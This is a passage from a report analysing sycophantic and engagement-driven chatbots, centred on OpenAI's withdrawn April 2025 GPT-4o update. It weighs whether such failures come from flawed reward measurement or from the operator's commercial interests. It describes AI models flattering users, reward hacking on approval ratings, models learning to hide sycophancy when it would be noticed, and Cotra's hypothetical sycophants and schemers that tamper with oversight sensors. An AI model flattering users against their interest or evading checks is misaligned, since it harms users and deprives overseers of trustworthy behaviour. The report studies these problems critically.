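# Sycophantic and engagement-driven chatbots: failures to serve the user, or conflicts between operator and user?

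## The question, and the terms it needs

A chatbot is sycophantic when it agrees with, flatters or validates its user at the expense of the truth or the user's own interest. The best-known case dates from April 2025, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT‑4o model and withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the update had gone beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had coached her into giving up her epilepsy medication before a fatal seizure that February. She used GPT‑4o, but long after OpenAI had withdrawn the April update. The allegations remain unproven, according to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly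 Assures Her*, and the medical findings do not establish that ChatGPT caused her death.

People who agree that a chatbot harmed its user can still disagree about what kind of failure it was. There are three main answers, and a single case may fit more than one.

GPT‑4o's sycophancy may have been a *single-principal failure*, meaning that the chatbot simply failed the one person it was there to serve. OpenAI trained it partly on signs of what people like when they read a reply, which can differ from what they would want after thinking it over. A charity that trained a model on the same signs could have made the same mistake, so this explanation doesn't require a profit motive. OpenAI came close to it in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it blamed itself for focusing too much on "short-term feedback".

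A chatbot may instead harm the user because the company's interest differs from the user's and prevails. This kind of failure is an *operator–user conflict*. A company that gains when people use its chatbot more has a reason to build one that they find hard to leave, whether or not leaving would do them good. Eight US states argued along these lines when they sued OpenAI in October 2026. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states treat the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company was working to manipulate users and build dependency.

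The conflict may also lie within the user. According to the lawsuit, Wan feared that her medicine was affecting her speech and concentration in job interviews. She had lived with epilepsy for more than a decade, and her seizures had made her reluctant to go out. A person in that position wants both to avoid seizures and to speak and concentrate well. These aims conflict, and a chatbot that helps her towards one of them is doing something she asked for. The conflict would remain under any operator and with any training data.

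### Principals, operators and users

A *principal* is a person or organization whose instructions an AI system's builders intend it to follow, or whose interests they intend it to serve. The word comes from law and economics, where an agent acts on a principal's behalf, as an estate agent does for a seller. The *user* is the person typing. The *operator* is the company that offers the chatbot to the public.

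A chatbot can have both the operator and the user as principals, usually without trouble. For example, when a user asks a supermarket's chatbot for a dinner recipe, it can suggest one that features the supermarket's own brand of pasta, which suits them both. Their interests conflict when the operator gains from something that leaves the user worse off. One can then describe the chatbot as serving one principal against another if the operator counts as a principal, and as betraying its only principal otherwise. Companies and their critics do not always agree on whether the operator counts, so it helps to ask whom the writer of any argument about sycophancy thinks the chatbot was supposed to serve.

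Another role is the *developer*, the company that trains the underlying model. OpenAI is both developer and operator of ChatGPT. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented or imitated personalities, has also trained its own models and offered them directly to the public. Many other firms build their products on someone else's model. For example, Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons* describes talking animals and robots that run on large technology companies' language models, including a Chinese toy rabbit marketed as using OpenAI technology. The toy's seller is the operator, a child is the user, and the developer may have no dealings with the family.

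This complicates the charge of conflicting interests. When one company holds both roles, anyone who suspects that it put usage first can examine its training and commercial decisions together. With the toy rabbit, the flattery might come from the developer's training, while the seller, who never chose it, benefits from the extra hours of play.

A New York law of October 2026 that restricts what chatbots may do with minors defines an operator as any person or business that provides a covered chatbot to a user, as well as any member, affiliate, subsidiary or beneficial owner of such a business, according to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026). Under that wording, a parent company could be an operator without ever having dealt with a user. Except when discussing particular laws, this report uses "operator" more narrowly to mean the company that offers the chatbot.

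### How a model learns from ratings

A chat model begins as a *base model*, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI describes two stages after that. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the company trains the model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. In *reinforcement learning*, the company scores each of the model's responses to a prompt, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely.

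The scores come from *reward signals*. OpenAI's signals address several questions together: whether an answer is correct, whether it is helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (the company's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The company says that the set of signals and their relative weighting shape how the model ends up behaving. In the simplest arrangement the total score of a response is a weighted sum,

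R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

where each r is the score from one signal and each w is the weight that the company gives it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the weights matter. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan, and training rewards two signals, accuracy and user approval. A frank reply scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval; a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on approval, the frank reply totals 0.80 and the flattering one 0.66, so training pushes the model towards frankness. With equal weights, the totals are 0.65 and 0.75, and training pushes it towards flattery. The switch happens once approval carries more than 37.5% of the weight, which can happen without anyone at the company deciding in favour of flattery.

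The April 2025 update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Researchers use the term *reward hacking* for the general pattern, in which a model in training finds a way to score well that its designers did not intend.

Human ratings are vulnerable to this even when the raters are not customers. Developers often train a second model, a *preference model*, to predict which of two replies a person would choose, and use its predictions as a reward signal. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a 2023 study by the developer Anthropic on 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that only volcanoes form mountains. Preference models sometimes scored a well-written reply that endorsed the misconception above a correct one. A rater who holds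 the mistaken belief would not know to mark the reply down for it.

### What an A/B test measures

Before a full release, a company usually runs an *A/B test*, in which some users get the new version, others keep the old one, and the company compares how the two groups behave. OpenAI says it looks at data including thumbs ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and "usage patterns," which it does not specify.

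One common measure of this type is the *return rate*, the share of users who come back within a set time. If 6,000 of 10,000 people on the old version return within a week, and 6,200 of 10,000 on the new one, the rate has gone from 60% to 62%. The company can be fairly sure that the new version caused the rise, because it assigned people to the versions at random. But it cannot tell from the rate why people came back. Some may have found the new version more useful, while others may have come back because it praised them or because they had begun to rely on it for company. A person whose problem the chatbot solved for good might not return, which would lower the rate for the version that helped them.

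Averages also hide rare but serious harm. If a change pleases most people slightly and seriously harms one user in a thousand, ratings and return rates will both look good. OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, and one in a thousand of those is half a million people.

### Approval, interest and engagement

*Momentary approval* is what a user likes, rates highly or chooses at the time of the exchange. Thumbs ratings record it directly. *Reflective interest* is what the same user would endorse with time, information and a clear head. Those conditions may never arise, so anyone who relies on reflective interest has to argue for it from evidence other than ratings, such as later regret or what the person told friends and doctors.

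After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". That would be a better measure than a rating made seconds after a reply, but it is still not the same as reflective interest. For example, a user may stay satisfied for a long time after a chatbot persuades him that he is a prophet.

The Model Spec offers a usable test for sycophancy on factual questions, which is that the facts in an answer should not change with the user's phrasing or stated opinion. A tester can ask the same question twice, once as a believer and once as a doubter, and compare the answers. Matters of opinion are harder to test, because the Model Spec calls for a "firm sounding board" and people disagree about how firm that should be. Agreement alone is weak evidence of sycophancy, since the user may be right. Kindness to someone in distress need not be sycophantic either, as long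 as it does not sacrifice the truth or the person's interest.

*Engagement* means how much and how often people use a product, measured for example by daily active users or the return rate. Sycophancy may raise engagement, but either can occur without the other. A chatbot could keep people talking by asking personal questions without flattering them, and one that praises every draft could bore its users into leaving. New York's October 2026 law lists flattery or sycophancy as one forbidden feature and unprompted questions about the user's emotions as another. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* notes that legislators left flattery and sycophancy undefined.

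A *companion chatbot* is one that can sustain a friend-like or romantic relationship. New York's earlier law, in force since November 2025, applies to systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship". The 2026 law covers nearly any conversational system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. ChatGPT is designed as a general assistant but can act as a companion, so it falls more easily under the 2026 law.

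### Why the label matters

If the problem is bad measurement, the developer should improve it by gathering ratings after a delay, testing for sycophancy before release and giving approval less weight. Fines would add urgency, but engineers would still need to work out what to measure. OpenAI roughly followed this measurement approach in 2025, when it promised new evaluations and said it would block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good.

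A conflict of interest calls for different remedies, because a company that knew exactly what its users would want on reflection might still choose what keeps them online, and better signals would help it do so. The usual remedies are duties that the company cannot waive, outside inspection, and bans. New York's 2026 law bans a dozen kinds of chatbot feature for minors, and a violation can expose a company to damages or the shutdown of its chatbot, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. California's governor signed a law that same autumn requiring developers to assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit.

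When the conflict is within the user, a ban settles it from outside, and some adults would reasonably object. The alternatives are choice and *self-binding*, in which people limit in advance what they can do later, as gamblers do when they sign up to be excluded from casinos. A user might set a daily limit that takes a week to lift, or tell the chatbot to argue against any plan to stop a medicine. In 2025 OpenAI promised a choice of default personalities and more control through standing instructions. Such instructions are a weak form of self-binding because users can rewrite them as soon as they become inconvenient. More control can even make matters worse if users adjust the settings when they want flattery.

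A wrong label can therefore lead to the wrong remedy. Regulators who see a conflict of interest in every case may ban features that some users have good reason to want, and a company that sees only measurement errors may keep refining its signals while its revenue still depends on how much time users spend.

### Timeline

- **24–29 April 2025:** OpenAI releases the GPT‑4o update and then restores the earlier version.
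- **Later in 2025:** Matt and Maria Raine sue OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam. OpenAI denies responsibility and blames his misuse of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.
- **November 2025:** New York's first law on AI companions takes effect.
- **13 February 2026:** OpenAI removes GPT‑4o from ChatGPT.
- **June 2026:** Florida sues OpenAI.
- **September 2026:** California's governor signs a set of child-protection bills, which include limits on chatbot sessions, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.
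- **14 October 2026:** Eight more states sue OpenAI, in separate but coordinated cases.
- **27 October 2026:** Bowen Wan's parents file their lawsuit.
- **28 October 2026:** New York's governor signs the law on chatbots and minors, with effect from 1 January 2027.
- **3 December 2026:** A federal judge in California orders the release of most of the ChatGPT conversations of the Tumbler Ridge school shooter in Canada, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). Those lawsuits centre on OpenAI's failure to alert the police.

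## The view that the chatbot failed its one user

Calling GPT‑4o's sycophancy a single-principal failure is a claim about its cause. OpenAI may well have wanted people to use ChatGPT more, but on this view bad measurement would have produced the flattery even without that motive. Similarly, a thermostat above a radiator leaves the rest of the room cold because it measures the temperature in the wrong place, not because anyone benefits from the cold.

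### How a useful measure goes wrong

The argument rests on Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it to control something. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, a hospital manager told to cut waiting times can hire more doctors or, more cheaply, start the clock later.

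Machine-learning researchers call the equivalent problem *reward misspecification*, meaning that the score a developer trains on differs from what the developer wants. Reward hacking is one result. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a position paper on large-scale risks from AI, argues that misspecified rewards will lead to more deliberate reward hacking once models understand their own situation. A model can learn to flatter without that understanding, because people tend to rate flattery well.

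An invented example shows why a developer might not see the problem coming. Let f be the amount of praise in a reply. Some praise helps by keeping a discouraged user going, but too much crowds out the criticism they need. Suppose the user's reflective interest is V = 2f − f² and their approval is A = 6f − f².

| Praise (f) | Reflective interest (V) | Approval (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
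| 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | −3 | 9 |
| 4 | −8 | 8 |

Between no praise and one unit, the user's interest and approval rise together. A developer who compares a curt model with a slightly warmer one will find that the better model gets higher ratings, and will reasonably conclude that ratings are a good guide. But interest peaks at one unit and approval at three. If the developer keeps training on the same measure with the same user, the model ends at three units, where the user is worse off than with no praise at all.

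OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update is consistent with this. OpenAI said that thumbs data is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and that each of the update's changes had looked beneficial on its own.

Neither formula refers to money, so a charity could make the same mistake. Suppose a charity offers debt advice through a free chatbot, pays for every conversation and wants its clients to need fewer of them. It trains the chatbot on thumbs ratings because it wants to know what helps. Clients may well press thumbs-down when told they must ring their landlord today, and thumbs-up when told they have been very brave. The charity ends up with a chatbot that comforts people while their arrears grow, and its bills go up if they come back for more. It would take experiments to establish whether real models drift this way with no commercial product behind them.

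Pooling many users' ratings makes the problem worse. When a company trains a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, most of them probably come from people asking about something minor, such as a wedding toast. The chatbot then responds to someone in a crisis in the manner those people liked.

### Cotra's sycophant

The word "sycophant" was part of this argument before ChatGPT existed. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) asked readers to imagine an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it and to make the decisions a parent would. The child can't see CVs or check references, so he has to rely on interviews and work trials he designs himself.

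Cotra sorted the applicants into Saints, Sycophants and Schemers. Saints want to look after the child's long-term interests. Sycophants do whatever makes him happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of his instructions, regardless of what happens later. Schemers want the company's wealth and power for purposes of their own. The child has no good way to tell them apart. If he asks candidates to explain their strategies, he will pick one that sounds good to an eight-year-old. If he gives each a trial and hires whoever made him happiest, a Sycophant does very well.

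The child stands for a person trying to train a powerful model, and the hiring process stands for training, in which developers mostly judge a model by its outward behaviour. In one of Cotra's examples, which is close to a consumer product, a model that gives financial advice earns approval when its customers make a lot of money, so it may learn to put them into Ponzi schemes, whose returns look excellent until the money disappears.

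The Sycophant has no agenda against the child. It harms him because he judges its work badly. The Schemer's interests do conflict with the child's, but they are the model's own. Cotra's story shows that the mechanism works without a company that profits from keeping the child happy, but it can't show that OpenAI's commercial interests played no part in 2025.

Her Sycophant is also much more capable and single-minded than GPT‑4o. She worried that future models might pursue human approval so literally that they would cover up bad news and tamper with the cameras and sensors people use to check on them. She noted that optimists find the analogy too anthropomorphic and expect models to act largely out of habit. This disagreement matters less for a chatbot that praises bad business plans, because flattery harms the user whether it comes from habit or from a desire for approval.

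Cotra pointed out that when a developer tries to correct bad behaviour by marking it down, the model may become a Saint or may learn to cover its tracks, and the two could look the same from outside. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, raised a similar worry about GPT‑4o in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025). He said a company that tells a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University told Goldman that fully addressing the problem would probably take substantial changes to how developers build and train models. If they are right, a company that sincerely wants a frank chatbot may go on offering a flattering one for some time, so persistent flattery is poor evidence of bad faith.

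### What developers have written into their rules

OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy before it released the April update. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the Model Spec of early 2025, lists "Don't be sycophantic" among the user-level rules. Adler complained to Goldman that OpenAI had trained and released a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones the company wanted for it. This is evidence for the single-principal view, because the training didn't produce the behaviour that OpenAI had publicly said it wanted.

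In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI distinguishes hard rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override, from defaults, which they can. Some defaults, such as tone, may shift with the conversation, but "user-level" defaults, such as truthfulness and objectivity, change only on explicit instruction, so that the user knows about the change. A user may therefore ask ChatGPT to argue for his side of a quarrel. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the October 2026 version of the Model Spec bars the model from inferring such a preference merely from a guess about what the user wants to hear.

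OpenAI has been stricter about dependence. Its *Model Release Notes* record that in October 2025 the company added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the chatbot. The section has root-level authority, the highest level, so nobody can override it in a conversation. A user could therefore ask for one-sided support but not switch off the guidance against isolation.

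A month earlier the company had added a section called "No other objectives". Its post of March 2026 describes this as a commitment to optimize responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". If OpenAI keeps to that commitment, any sycophancy that remains must be an error. In the same post, OpenAI says it treats it as "a serious bug" when training teaches a model behaviour that is inconsistent with the Spec. But the Spec covers the model, not the whole product. OpenAI has said that memory, which is a product feature, makes the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company has no evidence of a broad increase.

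OpenAI addresses the gap between approval and interest in the October 2026 revision of its Model Spec. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against one that privately decides what someone "really" wants, which it regards as a threat to the user's agency. If a user is about to send an angry email, for example, the model can mention that he might regret it and help him think it over, but it should not treat its forecast of his decision as a decision he has already made.

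Mowshowitz sums up the policy as warning people that they are being idiots and then letting them be idiots. He also complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and give no guidance on difficult cases. An angry email is a fairly easy case, but a person who has heard the warning about stopping a medicine and now asks only for encouragement is a much harder one. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI says that current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec.

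Anthropic drew a similar line in the constitution it published in January 2026 for its chatbot, Claude. It wants Claude to give weight to users' long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate requests, without becoming paternalistic. It considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. Claude should give emotional support to someone who relies on it for that, but should also care whether the person has other support. Anthropic considers flattery corrosive to relationships, and wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a trusted friend who does them good, not out of compulsion. It lets operators restrict what Claude does for users but not turn Claude against them.

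Both documents record what companies say they intend, and both companies benefit if the public believes them. But the documents do show that by 2026 two leading developers had accepted that pleasing users is different from serving them.

### What serving the user could mean

Developers who do not aim to satisfy people's expressed preferences need another aim. The obvious candidate is people's reflective interest, but developers would have to train the model on somebody's guess about what that is.

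Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest a way round this. They argue that preferences represent human values poorly, because a preference records which of two things someone ranks higher but leaves out much of what they care about in each. Some values also can't be placed on a single scale. So they propose aligning an AI system with the standards appropriate to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and having everyone with a stake negotiate those standards.

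A clear advantage of the proposal is that it can count sycophancy as a failure without predicting what the user will think on reflection. An editor who praises every chapter has failed as an editor, even if the writer enjoyed all of it and would still say so ten years later. But the operator has a stake too. If OpenAI or Character.AI helps decide what a good assistant or companion does, its interest in usage may influence the standard itself, and sycophancy is then less clearly just a chatbot's failure to serve its one user.

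Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, are more concerned with what happens over months. A person's preferences change during a relationship, including one with a chatbot, so Kirk and colleagues want developers to consider how a system behaves within a relationship where it helps to shape what the user comes to want. They use the term *social reward hacking* for a system's use of social and emotional cues to win short-term rewards, such as better ratings or longer conversations, at the expense of the user's long-term wellbeing.

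Their argument raises a problem for any test that relies on asking the user later. Someone who says after a year that her companion chatbot is the best thing in her life may be right, but she may also have drifted away from the people she could compare it with. Kirk and colleagues turn instead to basic psychological needs, which include autonomy, competence and connection with others. Whatever rating she gives the chatbot, a developer could check whether she still makes decisions without it and still sees her friends. These needs can conflict with each other and with what she wants in the moment, which gives rise to the idea of a conflict within the user.

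### The objection that somebody chose the measure

The main objection to the single-principal view is that someone has to choose a faulty measure. OpenAI decided to add thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward and set their weight. It then launched the update because test users had reacted well, although some of its expert testers felt the model was slightly off.

The objection gets stronger if one considers which errors survive when a company trains on imperfect signals. Some candidate models will be too blunt, too dull or too quick to send people elsewhere, and the company will notice this from poor ratings and falling usage. A model that is too flattering will pass the same checks. Even if nobody at the company wants flattery, it will tend to correct the errors that lose it users and release the ones that don't. The debt-advice charity is somewhat exposed to this too, since it may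 need good satisfaction scores to show its funders. The charge is then that the company had little reason to measure better, which is more serious than having measured badly once.

Someone who holds the single-principal view can accept all of this and still insist on the distinction. Suppose a butcher's scale reads 5% heavy. His customers lose the same money whether he set it that way or never tested it. But if an inspector shows him the fault, a careless butcher will repair the scale, while a dishonest one will look for a way to keep it. The careless butcher may still deserve blame and owe compensation, even though he didn't mean to overcharge anyone. We can likewise ask what a chatbot company does once it knows about the fault, when fixing it would hurt its business.

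OpenAI began withdrawing the April update three days after it finished releasing it, even though the people in its A/B test had liked it. This counts only a little in OpenAI's favour. Goldman reports that users had flooded social media with complaints and examples of the fawning, so a company that cared only about its business might also have withdrawn the update.

OpenAI also accepted responsibility for interpreting user feedback correctly, which amounts to admitting carelessness. But it said in the same account that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT‑4o for a while, and that it had no specific evaluation for sycophancy when it decided to launch. Failing to test for a known risk is harder to excuse than carelessness, especially when the error benefits the company that made it.

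## The view that the operator's interests won over the user's

A company that earns from usage has a reason to keep a flattering chatbot even after it knows how to measure flattery. OpenAI chose ChatGPT's training signals and their weights, ran the tests and decided what an update had to achieve before launch. It also gains when people use ChatGPT more, because usage brings subscriptions and supports the company's valuation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure. A reply that makes a user more likely to return therefore benefits the operator even if it leaves the user worse off.

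The invented figures for praise show how this differs from a measurement error. Praise f served the user's reflective interest V = 2f − f² and earned approval A = 6f − f², and a developer who mistook approval for interest ended at three units of praise. Now suppose that the operator knows V exactly, but earns money from approval because pleased users come back. It gives a weight λ, between 0 and 1, to approval and the rest to the user's interest, so it maximizes

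(1 − λ)V + λA = (2 + 4λ)f − f²

which is largest at f = 1 + 2λ. An operator that cares only about the user stops at one unit of praise. An operator that weighs the two equally goes on to two units, where the user is no better off than with no praise at all.

### A user who cannot check the work

Economists treat this as a *principal–agent problem*, in which the agent's interests differ from the principal's and the principal can't observe what the agent does. In the standard model, the principal sees only a result, which depends partly on luck, and ties the agent's pay to it, as a shop does with commission. The agent takes the deal if it is better than his alternatives, then does whatever suits him best given the pay. Commission makes him work harder, but it also makes his income depend on luck, and a cautious agent wants extra money for that. So the principal usually settles for less effort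 than she would want if she could watch him.

If the user is the principal and the operator is the agent, the user is in a worse position than the shop. She can't see the agent's action, which is the training. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues, about advertising, that users without access to training data or fine-tuning cannot check whether a company has tilted replies towards one product. They can't check for flattery either. The result is also hard to see, since someone who took bad advice about a quarrel rarely learns what better advice would have done. She pays the same fee, or nothing, whether or not the advice helped, so all she can do is leave.

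Patients can't check a surgeon's work either, and most surgeons don't exploit them. But surgeons need licences, answer for malpractice and must follow their profession's rules, while chatbot companies have faced few equivalent constraints.

### Several principals and one chatbot

Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Common Agency*, extended the standard model to several principals who want different things from the same agent, such as a broker who sells for several manufacturers or a firm that pays tax to several governments. Each principal separately announces what it will pay for each result, and the agent considers only the total. Bernheim and Whinston proved that, whatever action the agent takes, the combined payments bring it about at the lowest possible cost, though it may be the wrong action. Where the principals' inability to observe the agent's action would cause losses even if they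 cooperated, their failure to cooperate generally adds to those losses.

A chatbot company answers to its users, its investors and perhaps its advertisers. Suppose a frank reply is worth $3 more to a user than a flattering one, while the flattering reply is worth $1 more to investors and advertisers. The frank reply would leave the three groups $2 better off in total. But the user pays the same either way, so the only payment that depends on the reply is the $1 for flattery, and the company gives the flattering reply.

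The users could in theory jointly offer more than $1 for frankness. Shareholders do something similar, because voting lets them act as one principal even when they disagree. ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users have no such procedure, and losing one of them barely affects revenue.

Bernheim and Whinston's model fits a chatbot imperfectly. They assumed that every principal sees the result and can attach a payment to it, which users can't do. They also put the principals on an equal footing. If the agent is the chatbot itself, the closest equivalent to the combined payment is the total reward in training, and the operator sets every weight in that total, including the weight on user approval. Users can't raise that weight themselves, whereas a manufacturer who shares a broker with a rival can raise the commission he pays.

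### What staff neglect when return rates count

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked what happens when an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them. One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Suppose a teacher divides her time between basic skills, which the test measures, and curiosity, which it doesn't, and finds both equally tiring to teach. If she gets a bonus for scores, only the hours on basic skills raise her pay, so she spends none on curiosity. If she gets a fixed salary, she doesn't mind how she divides the hours she is willing to work anyway, so she will follow the school's wishes.

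If the unmeasured task is essential, the best bonus for the measured task is zero, even when that task is measured perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved this for a builder whose attention to detail the homeowner can't measure, and used it to explain why home-remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time.

A chatbot company can measure return rates within weeks. Finding out whether users still make their own decisions would take far longer and require more than a log of visits. The same gap exists in training, where human raters score single replies and do not see the effects of a long relationship, as Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* (2026) points out. If managers judge a product team by return rates, the team will work to raise them, even if no one wants to harm users. To change this, the company would have to reward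 return rates less, since measuring them more accurately would not help.

The debt-advice charity could have the same problem, so multitask theory alone doesn't support the operator–user view. The cases differ in who suffers from the distortion. A school wants curious pupils, and will drop the bonus once it notices that they have stopped asking questions. If a company's staff neglect users' long-term interests to raise return rates, the company gets more of the visits it earns money from. It shares the loss only to the extent that users leave, sue or complain in public, so it has less reason than the school to change the incentive.

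### Former insiders and the comparison with social media

Some people who make this argument have worked at OpenAI. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, tested how the company's language model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts while the companion app Replika was using it. She found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Her account is good evidence that some staff knew of the danger years before the April 2025 update, but it doesn't show why managers approved the update.

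Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over advertisements in ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that she had spent two years there guiding safety policies and helping to shape how the company built and priced its models. She fears that OpenAI is building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own ...", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI researcher quits, warns its unprecedented archive of human candor is dangerous*, though she does not object to advertising as such.

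In her essay, which DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, she also wrote that OpenAI already optimizes for daily active users, "likely" by making the model more flattering. But she based this on press reports, so it isn't independent evidence of what happened in 2025. Her point about incentives doesn't depend on it. OpenAI imposed on itself the commitment not to optimize for revenue or unhelpful time on the site, and can change it.

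Her comparison with Facebook is common. The essay *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (Schneier on Security) argues that AI companies have taken up social media's business of selling people's attention. In *AI's a suck up* (KIOS, 2026), Ishtiaque Ahmed, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, says that chatbots and social media both create "addictive, personalized feedback loops".

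The comparison best shows how a system can harm people without malfunctioning. Help Net Security cites Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who died from self-harm in 2017 after seeing a lot of material about depression and suicide on Instagram and Pinterest. A coroner ruled in 2022 that the content had contributed to her death, and found that the platforms' algorithms had shown her harmful material she had not requested. Any single recommendation might have looked harmless. Flattery can build up in a similar way over months of conversation, but it is harder to call it imposed because it usually responds to something the user typed.

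Social media and AI also differ as businesses. According to Semafor's *Sycophantic AI might make us meaner, research suggests* (2026), the *Financial Times*' data editor has argued that social media rewards attention and its companies can blame users for the content, whereas AI customers usually want factual information, often for important business decisions, and AI companies are held responsible for errors. This argument applies well to someone who asks a chatbot to check a contract, but much less well to someone who asks every night whether her sister was wrong to stop calling.

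### Would harming users be bad business?

A company that harms its customers can expect to lose some of them and be sued by others. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), a paper on AI systems that act for their users, notes that developers may be liable for what their systems do, and finds that many of the best ways for developers to protect themselves also fulfill their duties to users. If that holds for chatbots, serving users well also serves a company's long-run profit.

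How well liability aligns a company's interests with its users' depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a more flattering model brings in an extra 50 cents a year from each of a million users, or $500,000, and seriously harms 100 of them. Liability outweighs the gain if it costs the company more than $5,000 on average for each person harmed. If a successful claim costs $1 million, the company can expect to lose money when each of those people has more than a 1 in 200 chance of winning. The threat of lawsuits can therefore strongly deter companies from causing deaths. It does almost nothing to protect the thousands of people who become slightly worse at admitting fault, because they are unlikely to sue.

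Few users will leave a sycophantic chatbot. KIOS describes an experiment by Myra Cheng of Stanford University and her colleagues, in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either an affirming or a non-affirming AI. The affirming AI left people less inclined to apologize or take responsibility, yet they trusted and preferred it. Customers punish companies for faults they notice, and they noticed the April 2025 update because its flattery was absurd. Competition may therefore lead companies to make their flattery less conspicuous.

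OpenAI's answer, which its spokesperson Hannah Wong gave to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, is that it tracks return visits because they are evidence that people find ChatGPT "useful enough to come back to." The company calls its aim "healthy engagement," a phrase that a commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) dismisses as a euphemism for a more flattering and more addictive chatbot.

Wong is surely right about most visits, since people do return to tools that work. But OpenAI treats the return rate as evidence that it is serving people, and a higher rate also raises its income. A company with such a measure has little reason to ask how often the measure is misleading. Whether OpenAI did ask, and what it did with the answers, is therefore better evidence of its motives than the fact that it tracked return rates.

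Enrique Cortés-Rello, a specialist interviewed in Expansión's *¿La IA te dice lo que quieres oír* (2026), says there is no evidence that companies designed their models to keep people hooked. He thinks the models picked up the habit of humouring people from human writing, which is full of it. If he is right, companies did not set out to build addictive flatterers, but the operator–user view does not depend on their having done so. It requires only that the company would have removed the flattery, or removed it sooner, if flattery had driven users away.

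A company that charges a flat subscription doesn't necessarily gain from heavier use, because every reply costs it money. *Why I Deleted ChatGPT After Three Years*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, claims that even customers who pay OpenAI $200 a month are unprofitable. Such a company might prefer customers who pay and rarely log in, as a gym does.

But the company still doesn't want subscribers to cancel. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and flattery leads each subscriber to send 100 more messages a month, at two cents each. That costs the company $2 per subscriber each month. If a subscriber who was about to cancel stays for ten more months, the company earns $200. Leaving other costs aside, the flattery pays for itself if it stops one subscriber in a hundred from cancelling each month. A flat fee gives the company no reason to prolong a conversation for its own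 sake, but it does give the company some reason to make people feel that they couldn't do without the chatbot.

Advertising removes even that restraint, because longer conversations leave more room for ads. OpenAI began testing ads in February 2026 on its Free and Go tiers and maintains that they do not influence ChatGPT's answers, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-policy clinic. Hitzig acknowledged in her essay that advertising can keep powerful AI available to people who can't pay. The pricing model that best limits the conflict may therefore exclude the poorest people.

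### A duty of loyalty

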